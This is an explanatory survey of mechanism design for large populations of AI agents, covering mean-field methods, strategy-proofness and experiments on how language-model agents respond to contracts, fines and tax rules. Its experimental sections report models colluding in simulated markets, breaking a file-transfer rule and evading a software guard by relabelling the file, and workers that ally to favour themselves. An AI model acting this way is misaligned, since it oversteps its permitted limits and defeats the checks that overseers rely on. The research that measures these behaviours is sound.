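The theorem excludes strategies that create such a gap, where nobody makes a certain bid and the bidders above it exactly use up the goods. For all other strategies, the finite population again adds an error of order 1/√N to both the exploitability and the designer's score. The exclusion matters little, because a small bonus for randomising makes agents use every possible bid with some probability, which closes all the gaps. The resulting equilibrium is close to an exact one if the bonus is small.

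In the worst case, the bound for auctions grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Under some extra conditions it grows polynomially, for example if every bid has a positive probability and the way a bidder's value changes between rounds doesn't depend on the rest of the population.

### How AMID computes the mechanism

AMID, short for adjoint mean-field incentive design, starts with a forward pass that looks for the agents' equilibrium under the current θ. It keeps a number ζ for every action in every state at every step, and the probability of an action is proportional to e^ζ. In each of T iterations, it calculates how the population would be distributed under these probabilities and then the total reward, q, that an agent could expect after each action. It then updates every ζ to

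ζ′ = (1 − ητ)ζ + ηq,

where η is the step size and τ is the strength of the bonus for randomising. This method is known as *mirror descent*. Because better actions become more likely only gradually, a moderate step size avoids the jumping between servers described above.

The bonus shifts the equilibrium slightly. In the server example with no charge, everyone should use the fast server. At τ = 0.001, the value used in the auction experiments, 99.5% of the agents do, but at τ = 0.1 only 84% do.

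The backward pass calculates how the designer's score would change with θ. It is easiest to follow with the earlier, simpler learning rule, in which the share on the fast server moves a tenth of the way to its resting point each round. If there is no charge and everyone stays on the fast server for ten rounds, a small reduction in the final share would reduce the average delay by the same amount.

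Raising the charge slightly in the last round would lower the final share by 0.1 times the increase. The same increase one round earlier would lower it by 0.09 times the increase, because nine tenths of the effect survives the following round, and two rounds earlier by 0.081 times. If the charge were raised by that amount in all ten rounds, the effects would add up to 0.65 times the increase, the factor found earlier for a ten-round simulation.

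The algorithm carries only one number backwards, the *adjoint*, which is the effect that a small change in the current share would have on the final delay. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step back. In a larger game, the adjoint is a list with an entry for each ζ, and a single backward pass gives the slope for every parameter of the mechanism.

Standard software for differentiating programs would produce the same slopes, but it stores all the intermediate results of every iteration. AMID stores only the values of ζ and recomputes the rest. It can save more memory by storing ζ only at checkpoints. With T = 400, for example, it can keep every twentieth set of values and recompute the 19 in between when the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 40 sets at a time instead of 400, but has to do roughly one extra forward pass. With checkpoints spaced this way, memory grows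 as √T, while computing time still grows in proportion to T.

### Tests on congestion and auctions

Corecco and colleagues first tested AMID on a standard congestion problem, the beach bar game. The agents start evenly spread along a beach, and in each step they can stay put or move one spot left or right. They want to be close to the bar in the middle but dislike crowds. The designer tries to reduce crowding by charging up to 1/2 for each spot.

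The learned charges spread the agents more evenly along the beach, and raising the limit to 0.8 spread them further. Exploitability in the mean-field model stayed below 0.02 throughout training, and 1,000 updates took about three minutes on one graphics processor. However, the designer's score measures only crowding, not how far the agents end up from the bar, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the agents are better off.

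In the auction tests, the mechanism is a neural network with about 200,000 parameters. It takes the round number, the distribution of bids and the goods left as input, and outputs how many goods to sell and what the winners pay. The objective is revenue rather than social welfare. The baselines are a first-price auction, in which the highest bidders win and pay their bids, and three methods that randomly perturb the parameters.

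AMID produced more revenue than every baseline in the three main settings, which had four or five rounds, and in three others with risk-averse, risk-seeking or impatient bidders. The researchers tuned the perturbation methods and reported the best of ten runs for them, so the comparison doesn't appear to be biased against those methods. When the mechanism had no access to the bids, its improvement over the first-price auction was much smaller. A rule that responds to behaviour therefore seems to help in this problem, whereas a static rate is enough in the tax simulations, according to *Large Legislative Models*.

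In an auction with only about 100 bidders, revenue under the learned mechanism was already very close to the mean-field prediction. Another experiment tested exploitability in a first-price auction with 1,000 bidders. In it, 999 bidders followed the mean-field strategy and the last was trained by reinforcement learning, but that bidder earned no more than the mean-field strategy would have. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a better search might find a profitable deviation, and the test didn't use a learned mechanism.

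The saving in memory is clear. This table gives the time and memory for one gradient computation in the first auction setting, with the number of rounds increased:

| Rounds | Time, standard method | Time, AMID | Memory, standard method | Memory, AMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 s | 0.09 s | 2,760 MiB | 560 MiB |
| 10 | 0.25 s | 0.21 s | 8,746 MiB | 586 MiB |
| 25 | 0.71 s | 0.67 s | 16,960 MiB | 826 MiB |
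| 50 | Did not run | 1.72 s | Did not run | 1,076 MiB |

At 25 rounds, AMID uses 95% less memory but takes almost as long. Its memory use and running time don't depend on N, since the algorithm never represents individual agents, but they do depend on the number of states and actions. A bidder's state here is one of about a hundred values. The state of a language-model agent includes all the text it has read, so a designer would first have to reduce that state to a few categories.

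### Why one report hardly affects a price

A large population can also make agents more honest. The stronger version of incentive compatibility, in which truthful reporting is best whatever the others report, is also called *strategy-proofness*. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposes a weaker requirement. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if the most an agent can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the market grows. This must hold whenever the others' reports are drawn independently from the same distribution and every possible report has some chance of occurring. An agent may therefore know roughly, but not exactly, what the others will report.

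Suppose agents request identical units of computing time, and all winners pay the same market-clearing price. One request can change the price only if total demand is at the boundary between two prices. This becomes less likely as the market grows, much as the chance that a single coin decides which side wins a majority among n tosses is about 0.8/√n, or 8% for 100 coins and 0.08% for a million. In a large market, an agent can therefore treat the price as fixed and get what it wants at that price by making an honest request. If winners pay their own bids instead, an agent does better by bidding just above the expected market-clearing price, however large the market is.

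The same distinction applies when no money changes hands. Imagine a platform with three kinds of computing slot, A, B and C, each with room for 30% of the agents. Each agent names one kind, and the platform draws lots if too many name the same one. Suppose 60% name A, 20% name B and 20% name C. An agent that values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0 gets 0.5 on average by naming A and 0.8 by naming B, so it pretends to prefer B. It needs to know only which slots are popular, and its incentive to pretend remains as the number of agents grows. The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to assign pupils to schools, has this weakness.

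Azevedo and Budish classify many mechanisms in this way, including these:

| Mechanism | How it works | Does lying still pay in a large market? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price auction | All winners pay the market-clearing price | No |
| Pay-as-bid auction | Winners pay their own bids | Yes |
| Boston mechanism | Places go to those who rank them first, by lot if necessary | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance | Applicants apply in order of preference, and each place keeps its best applicants so far | No |
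| Bidding-points auction | Students bid for courses from a fixed budget of points | Yes |
| Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes | Agents get nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and the mechanism buys each one its best affordable bundle | No |

A mechanism limits what agents can gain by lying in a large market if no agent prefers another's outcome to its own. An agent that reports another agent's preferences is treated like that agent and slightly changes the overall distribution of reports. Without envy, the different treatment can't benefit the liar, and the effect of changing the distribution vanishes as the market grows. The possible gain therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. If agents envy only those who did better in a tie-breaking lottery, the bound on the gain shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth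 takes about 10,000 times as many agents instead of 100 times as many.

Without the condition that every report has some chance of occurring, a single agent could change the price even in a huge market. Suppose there are two units for sale per agent, and one agent knows that all the others will request two units at $100 each. By requesting one unit instead of two, it leaves a unit unsold and lowers the price from $100 to zero. Azevedo and Budish consider such detailed knowledge unrealistic. It might be more realistic among AI agents, because an operator that knows which model its competitors use could run the same model to predict their reports.

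Correlation alone does less damage to honesty than to the average delay. Honest reporting remains nearly optimal when the agents' reports depend on a few states of the world, such as high or low demand, provided that within each state the reports are independent and could take any value. The guarantee fails if copies of a model all submit the same report. It also assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the market, which isn't true of an operator that submits a tenth of the reports.

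Evidence from human markets supports the classification. Azevedo and Budish cite studies of strategic misreporting for every mechanism they classify as manipulable in large markets. In uniform-price auctions of government securities, by contrast, researchers found that bidders hardly understated their values, even with as few as 13 bidders. People may overlook small gains that software would find, so these results may not carry over fully to AI agents.

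Azevedo and Budish show how to repair some mechanisms that reward lying. Their modified version uses the distribution of the agents' reported preferences as an estimate of the population, then plays the original mechanism's equilibrium strategy on each agent's behalf. Honesty is nearly optimal in this version, and in a large market the outcomes are approximately the same as in the original equilibrium, provided the original outcomes change continuously with the agents' beliefs. The modified version works like the interface layer in the revelation principle, but the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities of the agents' types in advance.

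Strategy-proofness in the large is not a useful criterion for decisions that affect everyone in the same way. One vote among a million hardly ever changes the result, so every voting rule that treats voters alike meets the criterion, even though meeting it gives voters no positive reason to be honest.

### Several types and networks

The assumption that all agents are alike is often too strong. Suppose half of the agents in the server example have urgent jobs and lose 2 for each unit of delay, while the others lose 1. With half of the agents on each server, the average loss is 1 if the agents with urgent jobs use the fast server and 1.25 if the other agents do. The share x is 1/2 in both cases, so the designer can't tell them apart from x alone.

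A *multi-population* mean-field game solves this by using a separate distribution for each type of agent. Laurière describes a version in which each population has its own costs and responds to the distributions of all the populations. In the server example, any charge strictly between 1/2 and 1 puts all the urgent jobs on the fast server and the others on the slow one, without the designer having to ask how urgent each job is.

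In *Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026), agents respond only to the fraction of the whole population that takes each action, as they do here. In equilibrium, each type plays its best response. *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) lets each population have its own rewards and its own rules for moving between states. Strategy-proofness in the large also extends to a fixed number of groups, such as buyers and sellers.

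The members of one population may not know how another will behave. In *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026) have each population prepare for the worst plausible behaviour of some of the others, much as DRAM's payments must work for every plausible set of beliefs. They prove that an equilibrium exists and give conditions under which it can be learned when there is a bonus for randomising.

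More types make the model more realistic but also larger, and each type still needs many agents for chance differences to average out. Giving every agent its own type would bring back the original problem. The designer can instead treat roughly similar agents as identical. Corecco and colleagues note that this adds an approximation error that depends on how different the agents are.

Networks need a different extension because it matters who is connected to whom. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025), each agent responds to a weighted average of the others' actions, with weights that depend on the pair of agents. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the table of weights is replaced by a function called a *graphon*, which gives the strength of the connection between any two positions in the population. The paper proves that the equilibria of the finite games converge to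 the equilibrium of this limit. The weights are symmetric, so any two agents influence each other equally, as in the network theorem of Maheshwari and colleagues.

Averaging works less well if each agent deals with only a few others. If an agent has five trading partners who each independently choose an action with probability 1/2, the share of partners who choose it has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, however many agents there are in the rest of the market.

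The influence of a single powerful agent, like the large buyer in the AI Economist, doesn't average out either. For this case, Laurière describes *major–minor* games, which model the influential agent individually and the rest of the population as a distribution.

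## How language-model agents respond to rules and sanctions

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that agents respond to payoffs in a particular way, such as minimising their cost plus the charge or having no regret. To test whether language models do so, researchers put them in a game, usually tell them to maximise their own payoff, and change the rules. Most of these experiments involve between two and sixteen agents, so they test how individual agents respond and provide little evidence about very large populations.

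### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms in four social dilemmas. Three are two-player games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma (in which players undercut each other's price) and a trust game between an investor and a partner who may keep the returns. The fourth is a three-player public goods game. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

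The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. If both cooperate until the other defects, a player expects 2 points in each of five rounds, or 10. Defecting at once brings 3 and then 1 in each of four rounds, or 7.
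- **Reputation.** Players get a new partner every round and see that partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator with a published plan act for them. The plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then does best by delegating too.
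- **Contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay the other player 2, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2, whatever the other player does. This payment equals the externality, since a defection always costs the other player 2.

The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

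| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, though universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models play.

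The last column simulates evolutionary pressure. The population starts with equal shares of the six models, and over 1,000 steps higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones. Without a mechanism, this drives out the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that handle the mechanism badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. Because the models never change, the simulation can't show what would happen if an operator trained an agent specifically to exploit a contract, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work.

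The models departed most clearly from theory in how they responded to reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Reputation may work better when agents can refuse a bad partner. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an earlier system, RepuNet, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut their links to defectors.

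### Fines compared with a written prohibition

A platform often can't wait for agents to agree on a contract, and may want to penalise them itself. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests such penalties in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. The firms repeatedly choose how much of each good to produce, and a good's price falls as its total output rises. They can collude by each producing one good and leaving the other to their rival.

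The experiment used three 2025 models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times under each of three conditions: no governance, a written ban on collusion in the firms' prompts, and a *governance graph*. The graph is a public file that lists each firm's possible statuses, the evidence that changes its status, and the consequences. A firm can go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and can earn its way back. An ordinary program checks the firms' output against fixed thresholds. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

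The design is based on the condition that, to deter collusion, the probability of a sanction times its size must be at least the gain from colluding. If the firms gain 100 from colluding and face a one-in-four chance of a sanction, the sanction must be at least 400.

Collusion scored an average of 3.10 without governance, 3.02 under the written ban and 1.82 under the governance graph, on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance, 44.4% under the ban and 5.6% under the graph. The graph reduced the average score for all six pairs, while the effect of the ban depended on the model. The ban lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

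The firms did not always comply with the published rules. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 governed runs.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the collusion score uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that trigger the fines, so firms could in principle improve their score by splitting each market evenly while still restricting output. Total profit did fall by 16%, but fines may account for part of that. Second, the governed firms received a notice every round about their status, the penalties and how to recover, whereas the written ban was a fixed text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

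Written rules worked much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). A planning agent held a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. It earned 10 for sending the file to an outside specialist without approval, which was forbidden, 9 for doing so with approval, and between 2 and 10 for using an internal specialist. The planners ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Out of 384 runs per condition, they broke the rule in 46 when they hadn't been told about it, in 27 with a brief written rule, and in none with a detailed one.

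Different incentives may explain why the two studies disagree. Here, an agent loses at most 1 point by obeying, because it can ask for approval, whereas in the market experiment it gives up the whole profit from collusion. A forbidden transfer is also a single, easily recognised act, while market division is a pattern that emerges over many rounds.

Software enforcement had its own weakness. One guard checked the file's current label, and planners got around it in 22 runs, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2, by first converting the file into a form that the system labelled unrestricted. A guard that checked the original permission blocked forbidden attempts in 51 runs and let none through. In 44 of those runs, the planner went on to finish the task legitimately.

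### When the mechanism uses up resources

Payments in *CoopEval* only move points between players, so they use nothing up. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), promising payments can weaken the party that makes them. The study has three simulated settings:

- a bank with 15 depositors, who may withdraw or stay over 12 rounds;
- a borrower with 8 lenders, who may demand repayment or extend their loans;
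- a crowdfunding project that needs 14 units from 15 backers.

Early withdrawals and repayments can force the bank or borrower to sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for everyone else.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models: two from the GPT family and one each from the Claude, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. The Claude model, Claude Sonnet 5, is newer than the one in *CoopEval*. In each run, one model played every role, and each model had five runs per condition.

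In the comparison condition, agents could not communicate or make agreements. Under the first mechanism, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay agents for a binding promise to stay in. Under the second, it asked for such promises without paying. Under the third, the participants formed a coalition of their own. In all three, the simulation locked an agent's money while its promise lasted. The success rates were:

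| Setting | No mechanism | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repays everyone | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

A promised payment is due only if the bank survives, but it counts as a debt immediately. For example, a bank with assets worth 16 that owes its 15 depositors a total of 15 becomes insolvent if it promises each of them an extra 0.1, because it then owes 16.5. Banks therefore made few paid offers, and depositors committed less money than under the other two mechanisms. Paid promises produced the most project launches but the lowest total welfare of the three mechanisms in every setting.

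Zhang and colleagues' steering rule uses an insurance promise that costs the designer nothing unless an agent deviates. This works because the designer's solvency is never in doubt. A platform that funds incentives from the system it is trying to stabilise can't rely on the same argument, although an outside guarantor might. The comparison between paid and unpaid arrangements also doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because agents could leave the unpaid ones after giving notice and the mechanisms revealed different information.

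Locking up money accounts for some of the improvement, since locked deposits can't leave. But depositors who had made no promise were also less likely to withdraw when others had formed a coalition. Their probability of withdrawing stayed near 20%, whereas it rose towards 53% without a mechanism. Early commitment also seems to help. Runs in which agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed at most 10%. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not control how early agents committed.

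### Trading rules, order and wording

Even without charges or sanctions, the basic rules of exchange can change the result a great deal. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades create gains of 70, 45 and 5, a total of 120. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each of five trading rules:

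| Trading rule | Average share of the 120 | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100% |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post an offer | 71.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35.2% | GPT-5, 89.1% |
| Posted offers: sellers name prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54.8% | GPT-5, 74.8% |
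| Posted bids: buyers name prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.1% | GPT-5, 85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining: random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81.0% |

GPT-5 Mini, the fourth model, was never at either extreme. Some of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from random pairing, which often matches the wrong agents. Even if every agent bid its true value or cost, they would realise only about 84% of the gains on average. Gemini came close to that limit. The rest of the loss comes from the agents' bids.

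The same model can perform very well under one rule and poorly under another, as Gemini did in the call market and the continuous double auction. A designer who simulates a fee under one trading rule therefore has little basis for predicting its effect under another. The call market's strong average is also a reason to prefer rules that leave agents little to work out, since in that market the program does the matching.

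Agents can also favour the first offer they receive, as they did in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from Microsoft. This bias limits how much a charge can change agents' choices. Suppose the fast server is listed first in the server example, and 80% of the agents use whichever server is listed first. Then x can't fall below 0.8, and the average delay can't fall below 0.84, however high the charge. If the designer shuffles the list so that each server comes first for half of the agents, 40% of all agents use the fast server by default. To reach the best split, the charge then only has to steer to the fast server half of the 20% who don't choose by list order.

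Small differences in a rule's text also changed behaviour. When Abdullah X added the file's original permission to the detailed written rule, violations rose from 0 to 7 in 384 runs. In a separate experiment, telling four agents the numerical value of the cap on their shared resource changed how much they requested, although the cap itself was the same.

### Copies of one model and unequal agents

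The effect of correlated choices on welfare depends on how often copies of a model make the same mistake. None of these experiments measured that correlation directly, but the bank runs give some indication. Without a mechanism, four of the seven models lost the bank in all five runs, while DeepSeek saved it in all five. If every model had the same 23% chance of saving the bank in each run, the chance of a given model saving it in all five would be about 1 in 1,500. A platform whose users all choose the same model may therefore be very safe or very fragile, depending on the model.

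Mixing models doesn't reliably reduce collusion. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

Models also respond differently to the same mechanism. With the coalition mechanism, Claude went from saving no banks to saving five out of five, but one of the two GPT models still saved none. A designer who tests a mechanism on only one model could easily misjudge its effect on others.

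Agents can also get unequal results under the same rules. In Project Deal, a trading experiment by Anthropic, stronger and weaker agents did not do equally well. In *CoopEval*, with a mediator available, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.87 on average and GPT-4o scored 0.24. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. A population average would hide that users with weaker agents were falling behind.

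### Whether incentives are enough

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the best rules can leave self-interested agents short of the best outcome, and that agents must also be *prosocial*, meaning that they give weight to the welfare of others.

The argument starts from the fact that payments under a contract can depend only on what is observed. Suppose two agents work on a joint project. Careful work costs an agent 3 and brings each of them a benefit of 2, so it raises their total payoff by 1. But the agent that does it loses 1, and if careful and careless work can't be told apart, the contract can't make up that loss by paying more for careful work. Both agents are therefore careless. Now suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. Working carefully changes this sum by −1 + λ, so an agent does so if λ is above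 1.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that under any mechanism there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. It follows almost immediately that expected welfare falls short of the best possible under every mechanism. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover every relevant circumstance or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. The abstract in the conference listing of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* limits the claim to "common" mechanisms, where the preprint had "realistic" ones. In practice, the result's importance depends on how often a platform cannot observe what matters.

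They tested the idea on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B, in two-player games with hidden effort. The agents negotiated a contract, and in one condition a program enforced it. The table gives the results on the paper's measure of efficiency, averaged over the models:

| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
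| Prisoner's Dilemma, no stated goal | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, maximise group payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, maximise own payoff | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Stag hunt, no stated goal | 28% | 94% | 82% |
| Stag hunt, maximise group payoff | 100% | 99.5% | 98% |

When effort was not hidden, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, which is consistent with the theory. The efficiency figures overstate the loss in actual payoffs. Payoffs under enforced contracts were 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% in the stag hunt.

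The prosocial agents did well largely because their prompt told them to maximise the group's payoff, so the experiment mainly shows that models follow that instruction. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes experiments to distinguish cooperation that serves an agent's own ends from cooperation out of concern for others. The experiments would use only behaviour as evidence, because a model's written reasoning is sometimes unreliable.

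The agents with no stated goal mostly defected without an agreement but usually cooperated after making one that nobody would enforce. Such an agreement should make no difference to a purely self-interested player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither the selfish nor the prosocial model describes these agents well.

The opposing view is that rules have to work whatever the agents' motives. A companion paper by Pierucci and colleagues, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), treats alignment mainly as a matter of changing the payoffs that groups of agents face. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can meet its own specification perfectly and still take part in collective harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes the practical objection that prosocial prompts and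 training help only when model providers and users choose to adopt them.

Agents that are prosocial by default may score poorly, as GPT-4o did. From the models' play in simple games, Huang and colleagues estimated a λ of at least 4.1 for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other four. In *CoopEval* without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored −0.13 on average, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Generosity was only part of the reason, because it sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Operators would still have good reason to replace an agent with such results, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can cause a group of prosocial ones to collapse.

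Small incentives can also work where instructions fail. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld help even when they had nothing to lose by giving it and had been told to cooperate. Tiny rewards for helping made them more cooperative. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single cooperative agent can spread its behaviour to untrained agents through conversation in a team version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If that holds more widely, a platform could benefit from cooperative agents without controlling most of the population.

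The effect of prosocial agents also depends on whose welfare they count. Two firms that each maximise their joint profit will restrict output as a monopoly would, at their customers' expense. Agents that care only about one another would worsen the collusion in the market experiment.

A designer who can't control the agents' motives can often improve what it observes. In the project example, suppose the platform inspects one job in ten and fines careless work. An agent saves 1 by being careless, so a fine above 10 makes careful work the better choice. Whether the remaining gap is worth closing depends on what the inspections cost and how often they are wrong.

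## Language models as designers of the rules

In most experiments so far, people or numerical optimisers chose the rules. A language model can also design them by reading a record of what the agents did and wrote, then replying with a new tax rate, a piece of code or a paragraph of rules.

Using a language model to propose rules lifts two restrictions of the gradient methods. The designer doesn't need a formula for how the agents learn, and the mechanism doesn't have to consist of adjustable numbers. A clause such as "no refunds once a job has started" has no derivative, but a model can rewrite it. But a proposed change isn't guaranteed to raise welfare, so the designer has to test each one. Testing is simplest for numbers and code, which a computer applies the same way every time. The effect of a written rule also depends on how the agents and the enforcer read it.

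### A planner that revises tax brackets

*LLM Economist* replaces both the agents and the designer in the AI Economist with language models. In the main experiments, 100 workers and a planner all run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each worker's prompt includes a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker also has a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Workers choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and their income is their skill multiplied by their hours.

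Nobody retrains the models during a run. They improve only through what the program adds to their prompts, which is known as *in-context* learning. A tax year works as follows:

1. The planner receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. It replies with a change of up to 20 percentage points for each tax bracket.
2. In each step of the year, every worker sees its income before and after tax, its tax rate, its rebate and its recent history. It replies with a number of hours.
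3. The program collects the taxes, returns the revenue in equal shares and calculates each worker's utility.
4. The program adds the results to the prompts. For example, it may tell a worker that reducing its hours lowered its utility, so it should work more than 10 hours.

The program's feedback in the last step indicates which way workers should move, so the program does part of their learning for them. An operator's own agent would have to work out the direction itself.

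The planner's score is the sum of each worker's utility divided by its pre-tax income, which gives more weight to the poor. A worker's weight also rises when it earns less, so the score can go up even when the worker becomes worse off. For example, a worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 10 adds 0.1 to the score. If a tax discourages it from working, and its income falls to 50 and its utility to 8, it adds 0.16.

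### Tax years and prompts

The researchers varied the length of the tax year and compared welfare with a reference optimum. The number of revisions below is the total number of steps divided by the length of the year:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Planner's revisions (approx.) | Share of reference optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
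| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

After a change in taxes, the workers' utilities took about 120 steps to settle. If the tax year is shorter than that, the planner evaluates a schedule before the workers have finished responding to it. The result supports the separation of timescales that Maheshwari and colleagues use in their proofs, although the runs with short years were also much shorter overall, so the workers had less time to learn.

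The planner waits a long time to evaluate one schedule because it needs 12,800 replies, one from each of the 100 workers at each of the 128 steps in a year.

The planner's prompt contained one cue to explore new schedules and another to exploit the best one found. With both cues, the planner reached 84.9% of the reference optimum. It reached 77.9% without the exploration cue and 63.0% without the exploitation cue. Part of the planner's difficulty was therefore keeping to a good schedule, which an ordinary program could do by saving the best result.

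Larger models did better. After 5,000 steps, Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.84% and GPT-4o 98.20%. The researchers say they changed the model used in the simulation, so the gain may come from better planning, more responsive workers or both. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

### How good were the taxes?

In the main comparison, which used seven tax brackets, the planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93% over the 2024 US federal rates. A grid search starting from the planner's solution found a schedule that raised welfare by 114% over the same baseline.

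This kind of search could hardly do worse than the planner. The result shows that better schedules existed near the planner's, but not whether a conventional search would have found them from a different starting point. A fairer test would give the planner and a conventional search the same starting schedule and the same number of trials.

In a second setting, with three brackets, the researchers applied the Saez formula, again starting from the planner's schedule, and the resulting taxes also beat the planner's. *LLM Economist* claims in its abstract that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions, but in its detailed results the Saez schedules do better in both settings.

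The 93% figure is also hard to interpret because a percentage gain in utility depends on where the scale's zero is set. A rise from 10 to 19.3 is a gain of 93%, but if we add 90 to both totals, the same difference is a gain of about 9%.

Part of the gain also came from pleasing the workers. In the seven-bracket setting, a worker loses a fixed amount of utility if the model judges from the worker's biography that the worker is dissatisfied with its taxes. The researchers set this penalty so that being wrong about one bracket would halve a worker's utility. One worker's utility started about 30,000 units below what its income and hours alone would have given, and the gap had almost closed by the end. If a real platform used such a measure, operators could tell their agents to express dissatisfaction until their taxes fell.

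### Letting the workers elect the planner

In another version, the workers choose the planner by majority vote each year. Each candidate writes a platform and proposes a tax schedule. One sample platform promises to cut the middle tax rates to win over company founders, and to raise the top rate only modestly so that teachers won't object.

In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner, though nobody had programmed them to form an alliance. They kept their own utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Two workers can always outvote the third, so the vote gave the planner no reason to look after everyone.

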